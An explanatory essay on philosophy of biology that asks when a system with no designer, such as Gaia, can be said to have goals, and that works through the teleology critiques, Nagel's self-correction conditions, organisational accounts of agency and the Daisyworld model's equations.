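# When it is legitimate to attribute goals to a distributed system with no designer

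## The Gaia dispute and what it means to say a system has a goal

The Gaia hypothesis is that living things collectively regulate the Earth's atmosphere and climate, keeping the planet fit for life. The English chemist James Lovelock conceived it in the 1960s and developed it with the American biologist Lynn Margulis. *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere* (Lovelock and Margulis, 1974) argued that soon after life began, it gained control of the planetary environment and has kept that control ever since. Homeostasis is the maintenance of a variable, such as human body temperature, within a range by processes that counteract departures from it. Much of the argument over the next half century was about the words "and for" in the paper's title.

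In the phrase "by and for the biosphere", "by" means that organisms do the regulating. "For" names a beneficiary, and in biology it usually also explains why something exists. Saying that the heart is for pumping blood, for example, explains why animals have hearts. Read the same way, "for the biosphere" implies that the air has its present composition because that composition suits life. But nobody planned the biosphere, so it is unclear what could make such a statement true. The same puzzle arises when people say that a market seeks efficiency, or that a group of AI agents wants something none of its members wants. These are all goal attributions, or statements that a system, or something it does, is directed at a certain outcome.

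### From Mars to Gaia

In 1965 Lovelock was advising NASA on how to look for life on Mars, and he proposed analysing the planet's air. A lifeless planet's atmosphere should be near chemical equilibrium, where its gases have finished reacting with one another. Organisms push the air away from equilibrium by taking raw materials from it and releasing waste into it. The Earth's air contains both oxygen and methane, which react with each other, so something must keep replacing them. Lovelock and Margulis put the departure from equilibrium at about 30 orders of magnitude. They estimated that without life, nitrogen would fall from 780 millibars to about 1, with most of it ending up as nitrate in the oceans, and oxygen would fall from 210 millibars to about 1. In *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, Boyle (2025) compares sealed samples of air and surface rock from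 the two planets. Over 10,000 years, the Earth's air and rock would both change considerably, while the Martian sample would stay much the same.

The other observation was that the Sun has brightened by roughly 30 percent since the Earth formed, yet liquid water and life have lasted for more than three billion years. Lovelock and Margulis estimated that under the fainter early Sun, an atmosphere like today's would have left the planet a few degrees below freezing. They concluded that something had been holding the temperature steady.

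That conclusion went beyond the evidence. Chemical disequilibrium shows that organisms keep producing gases, but not that anything corrects the mixture when it drifts, an objection Boyle credits to the Earth scientist Toby Tyrrell. A planet can also stay habitable for a long time partly by luck. The 1974 paper went further, calling the atmosphere "a contrivance specifically constituted for a set of purposes" and asking what each gas was for. It estimated that methane production takes up to 5 percent of the energy that photosynthesis captures, and argued that methane ought therefore to have an important purpose. It suggested that methane might carry hydrogen to the upper atmosphere, where the hydrogen escapes and so sustains the level of oxygen, and that ammonia might keep rain from becoming too acidic. The paper admitted that such questions would be circular outside the Gaia hypothesis.

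### The charge of teleology

Teleology means explaining a thing by the end it serves. The charge that Gaia was teleological developed after Lovelock (1979) published a popular book that described living things as parts of "a vast being" with the power to keep the planet habitable. The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle, a friend of Margulis, found the book charming but was furious about its treatment of evolution. Doolittle (2022) recalls in *Darwinizing Gaia* that the *New York Review of Books* turned down his review, which appeared in *CoEvolution Quarterly* in 1981 with replies from Margulis and Lovelock.

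In the passages that Boyle reprints, Doolittle credits Lovelock with avoiding "the teleological trap" by assuming that natural selection made Gaia, much as it made bees that keep their hive at a steady temperature. But Doolittle argued that natural selection could not have produced Gaia, because an organism's effect on the global air or climate may not be felt for thousands of generations, and the first to benefit may be organisms that did nothing to cause it (quoted in Lenton, Dutreuil and Latour, *Life on Earth is hard to spot*). He was willing to grant that some of Lovelock's feedback loops exist, but doubted that they were "anything but accidental". In *The Extended Phenotype*, Richard Dawkins (1982) added that selection for well-regulated planets would require a universe full of dead planets whose regulation had failed, and some way for the successful ones to reproduce, whereas biologists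 know of only one biosphere.

Lovelock's position changed. In *Hands up for the Gaia hypothesis*, a 1990 commentary in *Nature*, he denied that he or Margulis had ever described planetary regulation as purposeful. That is hard to reconcile with the phrase "a set of purposes", though his claim that they had never credited living things with planning was more defensible. Kirchner (2003) collected three decades of formulations in *The Gaia Hypothesis*. The phrase "by and for the biosphere" still appeared in 1982, but in 1995 Lovelock wrote that "the Gaia hypothesis so stated is wrong". He replaced it with what he called Gaia theory, in which organisms and their material surroundings evolve as one coupled system, and self-regulation emerges from the coupling, at a state habitable for whatever organisms are then alive. Lovelock (2003) conceded that Doolittle and Dawkins had been right about the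 unit of selection, but offered Daisyworld, a model in which ordinary competition between plants steadies a planet's temperature, as proof that regulation can arise anyway.

*Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026), which defends Gaia, still defines the hypothesis in terms of benefit, as the claim that the emergent behaviours of life and its environment are generally beneficial for life. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (Hermida and Okasha, 2025) concludes that the traditional critique of Gaia was basically correct.

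### Four claims that run together

Part of the reason the argument has lasted is that people on both sides slide between claims of very different strength:

1. Life affects the planet.
2. Life stabilises the planet.
3. Life stabilises the planet because stability benefits life.
4. The biosphere aims at a habitable planet.

Nobody now disputes that life affects the planet, and the chemistry of the air is direct evidence for it. It is harder to establish whether life stabilises the planet, because that means comparing conditions with what they would be without organisms. Kirchner accepts that life and climate form feedback loops, but he thinks the climate may often have stayed fairly stable in spite of biological feedbacks. Steadiness alone is also weak evidence that life stabilises the planet. Hermida and Okasha point out that any planet that absorbs sunlight and gives off heat should settle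 into some steady state, and if it has life, biological processes will be part of that state.

The word "because" adds a claim about explanation. Organisms might steady the climate as a side effect of feeding and breathing, and benefit hugely from it, without that benefit explaining why they do it. The biologist Tyler Volk holds roughly this view and presents it as a development of Gaia. Hermida and Okasha call it a rejection, which is right if Gaia means the claim of 1974. If it means Lovelock's later theory, the disagreement is mostly about a name. Kirchner separately objects that benefit and stability can conflict. Organisms that improve their own surroundings multiply and so change those surroundings further, a feedback that amplifies change. The phrase "benefits life" also does not specify which life. Lovelock and Margulis themselves described the first free oxygen as a catastrophic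 pollutant that must have destroyed a vast range of species and driven others into airless mud.

Saying that the biosphere aims at habitability attributes a goal to the whole system. This does not follow from the claim about benefit. Animals have hearts because hearts benefit them, yet few people would say that a heart has aims of its own. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* reports a related caution from the philosopher Samir Okasha, who distinguishes between organisms being agents and merely acting as if they were. That distinction is at least as hard to draw for a planet as for a bacterium.

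### The parts of a goal attribution

We can assess a claim that a system has a goal only if we specify which system is meant, which outcome it is directed at, and what behaviour would count as not being directed at that outcome. All three have changed during the Gaia debate.

In 1974 Lovelock and Margulis defined Gaia as the biosphere plus every part of the Earth with which it actively interacts, but they also described the biosphere as the controller. In the later theory, the whole coupled system regulates itself. The two views classify the weathering of silicate rock differently. Warmth brings more rain, which speeds this weathering, and the weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the planet. If the regulator is the coupled system, it includes the rocks, but if the regulator is life, this chemistry is external to it except to the extent that organisms speed it up.

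The proposed outcome has changed just as much. Lovelock and Margulis listed the variables they suspected were under control: the chemical composition of air, ocean and soil, the acidity of the surface and oceans, and the surface temperature between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south. They took the target to be the conditions most favourable for life. In the later theory, the target is a state habitable for whatever is alive at the time, so it changes as the organisms do, and almost any history with survivors could count as success. Kirchner worried about this kind of flexibility. Stating a range in advance would avoid it. Lovelock came close in 2003, when he noted that the Earth's average surface temperature had stayed between 11 and 16 °C for ten million years and compared that spread with the range of human core temperature, but he chose the range after seeing the record.

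Lovelock and Margulis compared the Earth with a lifeless Earth, which they estimated partly by interpolating between Mars and Venus. Hermida and Okasha object that differences in sunlight, size and starting atmosphere can explain why the planets differed, at least early on, and that what needs a Gaian explanation is how long the Earth has stayed habitable. Another problem is that comparing the Earth with a lifeless planet can show that life makes a difference, but not that it regulates. Showing regulation requires a comparison with an inhabited planet whose organisms alter the air just as much but do not correct for disturbances.

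### What "no designer" rules out

Lenton (2025), in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, observes that since the nineteenth century philosophers have thought it sound to attribute functions only to artefacts, which somebody made for a purpose, and to organisms, where natural selection takes the maker's place. The biosphere doesn't fit neatly into either category. Lenton and colleagues think this put many scientists off Gaia, because goal-directed behaviour seemed to require an engineer and the biosphere had none.

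An undesigned system is one whose overall organisation nobody planned. A thermostat is for keeping a room at 20 °C because someone built it and set it to do that, and anyone in doubt can ask that person or check the drawings. The biosphere has no designer to ask, so any goal it has can't be identified this way. But the lack of a designer doesn't by itself show that a system has no goal, since animals have goals and nobody designed them.

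A system can lack a designer even if its parts had designers. People wrote the rules of a stock exchange and the software that places many of its orders, but nobody planned the resulting pattern of prices. Similarly, an AI ensemble, a group of interacting AI systems, can be made entirely of engineered products and still form a whole that no engineer had in mind. The makers' intentions then determine what the parts are for, but not what the whole is for, if anything.

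A designer can also plan some features of a thing and not others. In the late 1940s the cyberneticist Ross Ashby built a machine he called the homeostat. As Hermida and Okasha describe it, whenever one of its variables left a set range, the machine rewired itself at random until it found a new stable state. Ashby planned the search for stability but not the wiring that resulted from it.

### What people use an attribution for

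A goal attribution can be good enough for one job and useless for another.

Prediction is the least demanding test. Attributing a goal only has to give better forecasts than the available alternatives, whatever the system's history or inner workings. But it is easy to credit a goal with a successful forecast that a weaker assumption would also have produced. In 2003 Lovelock listed ten predictions from Gaia, several of them still untested or disputed. The first was that Mars has no life, which he considers strongly confirmed by NASA's Viking mission. That forecast needs only the premise that life alters the atmosphere. The forecast that the atmosphere will resist disturbance does depend on regulation, but on human timescales it has not resisted much. Kirchner calculated that while carbon dioxide rose about 35 percent above its pre-industrial level, the flow of carbon between the air and life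 on land shifted by only about 2 percent.

Explaining why a pattern exists takes more, because the goal or benefit must have helped produce the pattern or must help sustain it. Showing that the whole system is a cause is not enough. Arthur and Wilkinson note that economists readily say a recession caused mass unemployment, and nobody infers that the recession had unemployment as a goal.

Anyone who wants to intervene in a system needs to know how it will behave under pressures that may be new to it. In 1990 Lovelock warned that a planetary response such as extra cloud might at first mask greenhouse warming and then be overwhelmed. A government that attributed climate regulation to the planet without recognizing its limits would wrongly take the delay in warming as a reason to relax.

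Assigning responsibility is different again, because blame presupposes something that could have recognised a reason to act otherwise. Nobody blames the microbes that filled the air with oxygen, although they killed on an enormous scale. Predicting a firm's behaviour easily by treating it as a profit-seeker does not show that the firm can answer for what it does. People are much more tempted to blame a firm or a group of AI agents as a whole than they are to blame microbes, especially when no member chose the result.

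### Three tests

There are three main tests for whether attributing a goal to a system is justified. Under the self-correction test, a system has a goal if it reaches an outcome from many starting points and returns to it after disturbances. Under the selection test, an effect is a system's goal or function only if the system has the trait that produces it because selection favoured that effect. The third test is whether we can successfully predict the system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, a method the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance.

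The tests can give different results for the same facts. Suppose Doolittle was right in 1981, and the Earth has feedback loops that arose by accident. If those loops reliably restored a habitable climate, the planet would have a goal under the self-correction test but not under the selection test.

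## Self-correction as the test of a goal

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, with Wiener and Bigelow, first called behaviour purposeful if someone may interpret it as directed to a final condition, and admitted that this was vague. They then gave "teleological" a narrower meaning that an engineer could check. Behaviour is teleological if the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does next.

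This definition does not depend on who made a thing or why. A clock has a designer with a purpose, but its hands do not move toward a final state. A gun can serve a purpose, but anyone can also fire it at random. A torpedo that homes in on a ship differs from both because it corrects its own course. If self-correction is what matters, a system with no designer can have a goal, which makes the definition relevant to Gaia. The definition also removes an old objection to teleology, that a future event would have to cause a present one, because the torpedo turns in response to sound that is reaching it now.

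### One feedback loop

Take a heating system set to 20 °C, and suppose that someone opens a window in winter.

1. The room cools from 20 °C to 16 °C.
2. A sensor registers the change. In older thermostats this is a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes.
3. The controller compares the reading with the setting, which gives an error of 4 degrees.
4. The boiler supplies heat in response to the error.
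5. The room warms, so the error shrinks, and the heating falls off with it.

The feedback is negative because the response opposes the error. With positive feedback, a colder room would get less heat and keep cooling.

The size of the response matters as well as its direction. Suppose the system can cool as well as heat, and at each step it shifts the temperature back by *k* times the current error. Each new error is then (1 − *k*) times the last. If *k* is 0.5, an error of 4 degrees shrinks to 2, then 1, then 0.5. If *k* is 1.5, the temperature overshoots each time but still settles, with errors of 4, −2, 1 and −0.5. If *k* is 2.5, the errors are 4, −6, 9 and −13.5, so each correction leaves the temperature further from the target.

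Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine with this last fault. It steers towards a moving light, overshoots, turns back too hard, and swings more and more widely until it misses. They compared it with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand shakes more as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

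A self-correction test that requires success would wrongly deny that the patient has a goal, since the patient clearly means to drink but never manages to. It would also fail for an example in Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), a salmon whose home stream has dried up, so that the place it is trying to reach no longer exists. The test could instead require only that a system reach the outcome under normal conditions, but then someone has to decide which conditions are normal. A thermostat's manufacturer can specify them, but nobody has done so for the Earth.

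### Nagel's conditions

The philosopher Ernest Nagel developed the cybernetic idea in a 1961 book, *The Structure of Science*, and in lectures he gave in 1977. He drew on Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), which sought a single account of goals for people, for organisms without intentions and for machines. Nagel regarded goal-directedness as a property that a system has because of the way its parts are organised. He set three conditions:

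- Plasticity: the system can reach the outcome by different routes or from different starting points.
- Recovery: within limits, the system adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the outcome. Nagel called this "persistence", a word that in the Gaia debate usually means lasting a long time.
- Orthogonality: the variables that control the system can vary independently. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, explains this as a demand for at least two variables that no known law of nature ties together.

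Nagel took orthogonality from Sommerhoff to avoid attributing a goal to a marble in a bowl. The marble has plasticity, since it ends up at the bottom from anywhere on the inside surface, and recovery, since it rolls back after any flick that doesn't send it over the rim. But few people would say that it is trying to get to the bottom. The marble lacks orthogonality because, given the slope and gravity, its position determines the force that pulls it back, so the two cannot vary independently.

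A thermostat meets all three conditions. It can bring a room to 20 °C from 5 °C or 15 °C, and it compensates for an open window. It meets the orthogonality condition because any room temperature can physically occur with any boiler output. If someone cuts the wire to the thermostat, the boiler may well run in a hot room or stay off in a freezing one. Normally, only the connections between the parts prevent these combinations.

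Nagel's own example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 percent. *Goal-directed systems and the good* (Bedau 1992) describes the two main parts of the system: the kidneys take water out of the blood, and the muscles release water into it. The kidneys remove more water after a long drink and less after heavy sweating, when the muscles also release more. The blood can therefore return to 90 percent from above or below, through different combinations of the two processes. Orthogonality also holds, because no law of physics ties the kidneys' activity to the state of the blood. In diabetes insipidus, for example, the hormonal signal to the kidneys is missing or has no effect, and they keep passing large amounts of water even when the blood is short of it.

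### Does orthogonality exclude the marble?

Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau, a philosopher, tries six interpretations and rejects them all.

The weakest version of the condition requires at least two independent variables to govern the system. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature. Temperature and gravity vary independently, but the pendulum still has no goal. If the condition requires two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet meets it, since gravity and magnetism both pull the pendulum back. Also requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it excludes the blood too, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.

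In Nagel's revised account, the disturbance and the response to it must be independent apart from the connection that the system itself creates. Requiring complete independence would exclude nearly every real case, because in any regulator that works, the response matches the disturbance. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that controls the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. Bedau answers that the same is true of the marble in the bowl. If the bowl is shattered, the marble's displacement no longer produces a matching pull, so the marble's return also depends on how the parts are arranged.

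The sixth interpretation requires a complicated causal link between disturbance and response. Bedau responds with a pendulum that meets this requirement but still has no goal. It hangs from a balloon on a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, in a chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

The shattered bowl is the least convincing of these replies. We can cut a thermostat's link between the room and the boiler, or the link between a governor and its engine, and both ends will still work. The bowl has no such link. Anything that stops the marble's position from determining the pull also destroys what pulls it back. An early cybernetics paper, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, points to the reason by describing a feedback circuit as one where information circulates and energy is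 immaterial. If orthogonality means that a separate signal must connect the error to the response, it does exclude the marble. It also excludes the Golden Gate pendulum, because the number of vehicles on a bridge carries no information about where the bob is.

Applied to the Earth, this stricter version of the condition might exclude the purely chemical part of any planetary regulation and admit the part that runs through organisms. When silicate weathering cools a warm planet, the warmth acts on the chemistry directly, so there is no separate signal to cut. That loop looks more like the marble than the thermostat. Plant growth is a better candidate, since different species respond quite differently to the same warmth and no law of physics dictates which response a plant must have.

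Rosenblueth and colleagues also excluded the marble in another way. They counted only active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, and a marble climbs and returns on the energy of the push. But a system can easily meet that requirement without having a purpose. For example, a battery-powered electromagnet can pull a steel ball back to the centre of a table, so that the ball's return doesn't depend on the push.

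Okasha concludes that attempts to make Nagel's approach work have arguably failed. One difficulty he lists is excluding the marble, and another is that a system's behaviour seldom settles which of several outcomes is its goal. The biologist Ernst Mayr looked for the answer inside the system, in a program produced by natural selection, which makes history part of the test.

### Accepting the marble

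Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, instead accepts that the marble is goal-directed, though only barely. He thinks we resist this because we understand the marble too well. Nagel himself admitted that before Newton a pendulum might well have counted as goal-directed. Babcock asks us to imagine that scientists discover a law that predicts almost perfectly how microbes seek food. The microbes would seem more mechanical, but they would behave exactly as before, so it would be odd to conclude that they had never been seeking food.

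Nagel worried that, on this position, nearly every process would have a goal and the word would no longer distinguish anything. Babcock replies that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and the further a thing can stray and still return, the more goal-directed it is. A falling rock is barely goal-directed, a marble slightly more so, and a torpedo or a growing embryo much more so. This scale is appealing but flawed, because a marble in a bowl the size of a stadium can stray much further than one in a cereal bowl, and surely it isn't any more purposeful. Tugby, in *Teleology*, is nearly as liberal as Babcock and suggests that the Earth's water and rock cycles might well be goal-directed systems.

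Babcock's position is based on a theory, proposed in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023), that a larger structure always directs the smaller thing inside it. Babcock and McShea call such a structure a field, by which they mean anything physical that extends over a region and influences what is in it, including a chemical gradient, the sound around a ship, gravity and even an advertising campaign.

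Babcock and McShea's main example is a bacterium near food. It swims in straight runs, and between runs it tumbles into a random new direction. It runs for longer when the food concentration is rising, so on average it moves towards the source. The bacterium needs the right molecular machinery to do this, but the information about where the food is lies in the gradient, not inside the bacterium. Because the gradient is present throughout the region, it can guide the bacterium from any starting point, or after a collision with a grain of sand. This is the theory's explanation of plasticity and recovery, which Babcock and McShea regard as signs of goal-directedness rather than its definition.

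Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, also describe an experiment on dung beetles. A beetle that has collected a ball of dung must leave the pile before a rival steals the ball, and it keeps a straight course by the polarised light in the sky. When researchers blocked the beetles' view of the sky with small head shields, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

The experiment shows that the beetle needs the sky to steer. It is less clear that the sky gives the beetle its goal, since an insect walking towards the dung could use the same light. Likewise, one kind of bacterium may swim up a gradient that another swims down. The field provides information about direction, but the right direction depends on the organism. Babcock and McShea partly grant this when they say that knowing about a field is not enough to tell whether a given thing will pursue a goal in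 it.

### What could direct a planet?

If a system's direction always comes from something larger, Gaia's direction must come from something larger than the biosphere. Sunlight carries no information about which temperatures suit life, so the Sun, though the obvious candidate, is a poor source of direction. Its brightening over the Earth's history has been a disturbance to correct for.

The theory allows another answer, because the field needs to surround only the thing it guides and can itself be part of a larger system. Thyroid hormones circulate throughout the body and act on the brain, heart, liver and muscles. Since the hormones and the organs both belong to the animal, the animal is directing itself, which is what Babcock and McShea mean by agency. Carbon dioxide similarly spreads through the whole atmosphere and affects plants everywhere. A project described by the John Templeton Foundation,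 with McShea as a co-investigator, proposes a geochemical or climatic "field" of this kind. The field would contain the great chemical cycles and the organisms involved in them, affect how long they last relative to one another, and change in response to them.

A field like that could direct many things inside the planet without giving the planet a goal. Plants in it grow towards light, microbes swim towards food, and the cycles that last are the ones that suit prevailing conditions. None of this has to keep the climate habitable. Agency in Babcock and McShea's sense also requires little. They attribute some to hurricanes, because a hurricane's rotation directs the eye and the eye wall within it. The Earth may have agency on the same grounds, but this kind of agency does not imply looking after anything.

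### Steady at what value?

If a system corrects itself using a proper signal and always returns to the same state, that shows that something holds a variable steady, but not that the variable's value is good for the system or for anything in it. For example, a planet covered in ice reflects most of the sunlight that reaches it, and so tends to stay frozen. It may recover very reliably from small disturbances even though nearly everything on its surface is dead.

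It can also be hard to tell which variable the system is holding steady. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which plankton move up and down in the water during the day. Experiments with artificial lights show that they are responding to the intensity of light. But they probably benefit from moving because of something that varies with light, such as the risk of meeting a predator. The self-correction test identifies light as the target, although light itself may not benefit the plankton. Nobody can run a similar experiment on the Earth, varying the temperature and the oxygen separately to find out which one the planet holds steady.

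Bedau thinks a marble in an ordinary bowl has no goal because its behaviour doesn't benefit anything. He imagines an animal with an organ made of a marble in a bowl. The animal keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. This marble moves exactly as it would in an ordinary bowl, but it serves a goal because its behaviour is good for the animal. If he is right, we cannot tell whether a system has a goal from its dynamics alone.

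Value also explains how a regulator can be faulty. A thermostat that holds a room at 35 °C has plasticity and recovery with respect to that temperature, so by the self-correction test alone it works perfectly and its goal is 35 °C. We call it faulty because 35 °C is bad for the people in the room.

Bedau's proposal applies only to things that can be better or worse off, regardless of what anyone else thinks about them. He accepts that plants qualify, but a vortex in a draining bath does not, even though it needs a steady supply of water to keep going. So before we can say that the Earth's temperature is good for Gaia, we have to know whether Gaia is more like a plant or a vortex, which is close to the question we began with.

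### Keeping itself going

The organisational account is meant to distinguish the plant from the vortex without presupposing value. The parts of a living cell, such as enzymes and membranes, wear out, and their activity produces their replacements. If this activity stops, the cell falls apart. The cell therefore has a stake in its own activity, and its basic goal is to continue.

The philosophers of biology Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio set out the view in full in 2015. They hold that a bacterium swimming up a food gradient is a minimal agent because its processes maintain one another. For them, as Babcock and McShea point out, the gradient only triggers the movement. When there is no food nearby, the bacterium's runs and tumbles contribute nothing to keeping it alive, so Moreno and Mossio would probably not count them as agency. But Babcock and McShea would say that the bacterium, although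 it will starve, has more agency than it had in the gradient, because nothing outside is directing it.

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed in 2009 that an agent must be a distinct individual, must be the source of its own activity, and must regulate that activity by norms that arise from its need to maintain itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, place this proposal in a tradition that goes back to Ross Ashby, who built the homeostat. They object that returning to a preferred state is too weak a requirement, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all do it. The objection fits Ashby better than it fits Barandiaran and his colleagues, who also require an agent to be a self-maintaining individual. López-Díaz and Gershenson also object, against Moreno and Mossio, that agency risks becoming an unexplained property of living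 things unless someone specifies what evidence would count against it.

Their account distinguishes autonomy, goal-directedness and agency, which other writers conflate. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that make it what it is. A constraint is anything that channels a process, as an enzyme channels a reaction. A system is goal-directed if its activity is biased towards keeping it viable. To be an agent, it must also adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen, so a system can have a goal without being an agent.

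On the organisational account, the marble has no goal, and the thermostat has only the goal that its owner gives it, because it does nothing to make or repair its own parts. Blood, by contrast, depends on working kidneys and muscles, which in turn need blood with the right amount of water in it. The body's target is about 90 percent water because the animal cannot live with a value far from that. The account also explains why a kidney that held the blood at a lethal value would be malfunctioning, however steadily it did so.

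### A candle flame and a forest

A candle flame is a hard case because it too keeps itself going. Its heat melts wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapour and burns, producing more heat. Hot air rising from the flame draws in fresh oxygen. The flame also recovers after a gentle puff. If self-maintenance were enough for a goal, the flame would have the goal of burning.

Defenders of the account can answer that the flame doesn't rebuild what it depends on, since it uses up the wax and the wick but makes neither. It also doesn't change what it does when the wax runs low. A bacterium that is short of food can search for more, while the flame shrinks and goes out. This seems to me a good answer for the flame, although it works less well for a hurricane, which builds the eye wall that then helps to organise its winds. The answer also moves the account some distance from the original test, because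 the flame now fails mainly for not building itself and only secondarily for being bad at correcting errors.

A forest does much better on rebuilding. Fallen leaves feed fungi and bacteria, which release nutrients that the trees use to grow new leaves. The canopy keeps the soil moist, and roots stop it from washing away. But it is hard to say where the forest ends. A cell makes its own membrane, which marks off the processes that belong to the cell. Seeds, deer, rain and nitrogen all cross the edge of a forest, and the forest builds nothing there to keep them in or out. We might draw the boundary around whatever both depends on the rest of the forest and supports it, but this dependence weakens gradually. A bird that spreads seeds in the forest for two months and spends the rest of the year on another continent is partly in the system and partly outside it. Babcock and McShea meet a similar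 problem with ant colonies, where a single ant may be less an agent than a part of one, and they accept that agency is a matter of degree. This is harder to accept if the goal is the system's own continuation, because we then have to specify which system is continuing.

Anyone who attributes the goal of continuing to an ecosystem also has to specify what counts as continuing. Suppose a fire turns a forest into grassland, and grazing animals and further fires then keep the trees from coming back. One observer will say that the forest has died, and another that the ecosystem has changed state and is maintaining itself as well as ever. They disagree about whether the system failed to reach its goal, and more measurements of the soil and the grass will not settle the disagreement.

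The Earth has a clearer edge than a forest, at least at the top, since very little matter crosses between the atmosphere and space. Its continuation is harder to define, though, because the survival of some form of life is as easy a target to meet here as it was in Lovelock's later theory. López-Díaz and Gershenson set a stricter test by requiring a bias towards viability. A frozen planet can be as stable as a temperate one, so the Earth would have to return to habitable states more readily than it settles into dead ones, and organisms would have to be part of the reason.

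## Does the Earth regulate itself? Daisyworld and the geological record

Lovelock devised Daisyworld in 1981 to answer Doolittle and Dawkins. He wanted to show only that planetary regulation is consistent with natural selection, not to describe the real Earth. *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (Watson and Lovelock, 1983) sets out the mathematics. It describes an imaginary planet with no clouds and almost no greenhouse effect, where the only organisms are black daisies and white daisies. The planet's sun slowly brightens, as ours has.

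### The equations of Daisyworld

The first equation balances the planet's energy. A surface's albedo is the fraction of sunlight it reflects. Watson and Lovelock used 0.25 for ground covered by black daisies, 0.75 for white daisies and 0.5 for bare soil. The planet's albedo, *A*, is the average of these values, weighted by area. The planet's temperature settles where the heat it radiates equals the sunlight it absorbs:

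σ(*T* + 273)⁴ = *SL*(1 − *A*)

Here *T* is the planet's temperature in °C, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates a body's temperature to the heat it radiates. *S* is 917 watts per square metre, and *L* is the sun's brightness relative to a standard value of 1.

The second equation gives the local temperature of each stand of daisies. A black stand absorbs more light than the planet does on average, so it is warmer than average, and a white stand is cooler. For a stand with albedo *A*ᵢ, the local temperature is:

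*T*ᵢ = *T* + 20(*A* − *A*ᵢ)

The number 20 is the heat-exchange parameter, so a stand with an albedo 0.1 below the planet's average is 2 degrees warmer than the planet. If heat flowed perfectly between stands, the parameter would be zero and they would all have the same temperature.

Growth depends only on the local temperature:

β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − *T*ᵢ)²

Both kinds of daisy grow fastest at 22.5 °C, where β is 1, and stop growing at 5 °C and 40 °C.

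Finally, if *b* and *w* are the fractions of the planet covered by black and white daisies, and *x* is the fraction still bare, the populations change as follows:

d*b*/d*t* = *b*(*x*β_b − 0.3)

d*w*/d*t* = *w*(*x*β_w − 0.3)

New daisies need bare ground, so growth slows as the planet fills up. The death rate is 0.3 for both kinds.

### Where the temperature settles

Suppose both kinds of daisy survive and their areas have stopped changing. We can then find their temperatures in four steps.

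1. Each population is steady only if *x*β equals 0.3. Both kinds share the same bare ground, so they must have the same growth rate.
2. The growth curve is symmetrical and the black daisies are warmer, so the black daisies must be as far above 22.5 °C as the white ones are below it.
3. By the local temperature rule, the two stands differ by 20 × (0.75 − 0.25), which is 10 degrees.
4. The black daisies are therefore at 27.5 °C and the white daisies at 17.5 °C.

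None of these steps depends on the sun's brightness, so as long as both kinds of daisy survive, a brighter sun changes how much ground each covers but not how warm each is. Both grow at 0.918 of the maximum rate, and together they always cover about 67 percent of the planet.

The planet's own temperature does change. Putting the white daisies' 17.5 °C into the local temperature rule gives *T* = 32.5 − 20*A*, and the black daisies' 27.5 °C gives the same result. A brighter sun favours white daisies, which raise the planet's albedo, and a higher albedo means a lower planetary temperature. So the planet cools as its sun brightens. Solving this together with the energy balance gives the following values:

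| Brightness of the sun (*L*) | Lifeless planet | Planet with daisies | Black cover | White cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6 °C | 24.6 °C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 26.9 °C | 21.8 °C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 40.9 °C | 20.1 °C | 10% | 58% |

The lifeless planet warms by about 30 degrees over this range, while Daisyworld cools by less than 5.

The feedback works through ordinary competition. When the sun brightens, both stands warm slightly. The white daisies were colder than their optimum, so they grow faster, while the black daisies were already too warm, so they grow more slowly. White daisies take over ground from black ones, and the planet reflects more light. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) calls this rein control because the two kinds pull the temperature in opposite directions.

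Daisies can regulate the planet's temperature even when they push it in only one direction. With only black daisies, the planet warms past their optimum until the heat limits their growth, and the temperature settles there. Watson and Lovelock also tried to break the regulation by putting white clouds over the black daisies, so that both kinds cooled the planet. The black daisies were still warmer than the white ones and drove them to extinction, but the temperature stayed fairly steady, on the cold side of the optimum. Watson and Lovelock concluded that regulation occurs because growth peaks at an optimum temperature. Whichever way organisms push the temperature, they eventually move it far enough from the optimum to slow their own growth.

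Lenton and Lovelock (2001) measured the limits of this regulation in *Daisyworld revisited*, using nearly the same values. The daisies survived at brightnesses from 0.68 to about 1.5. Over that range a lifeless planet would warm by 60 degrees, but Daisyworld's surface stayed within a range of 11 degrees. At the upper limit the last white daisies overheated and the temperature jumped. The bare planet was then too hot for white daisies to return until the brightness had fallen to 1.16.

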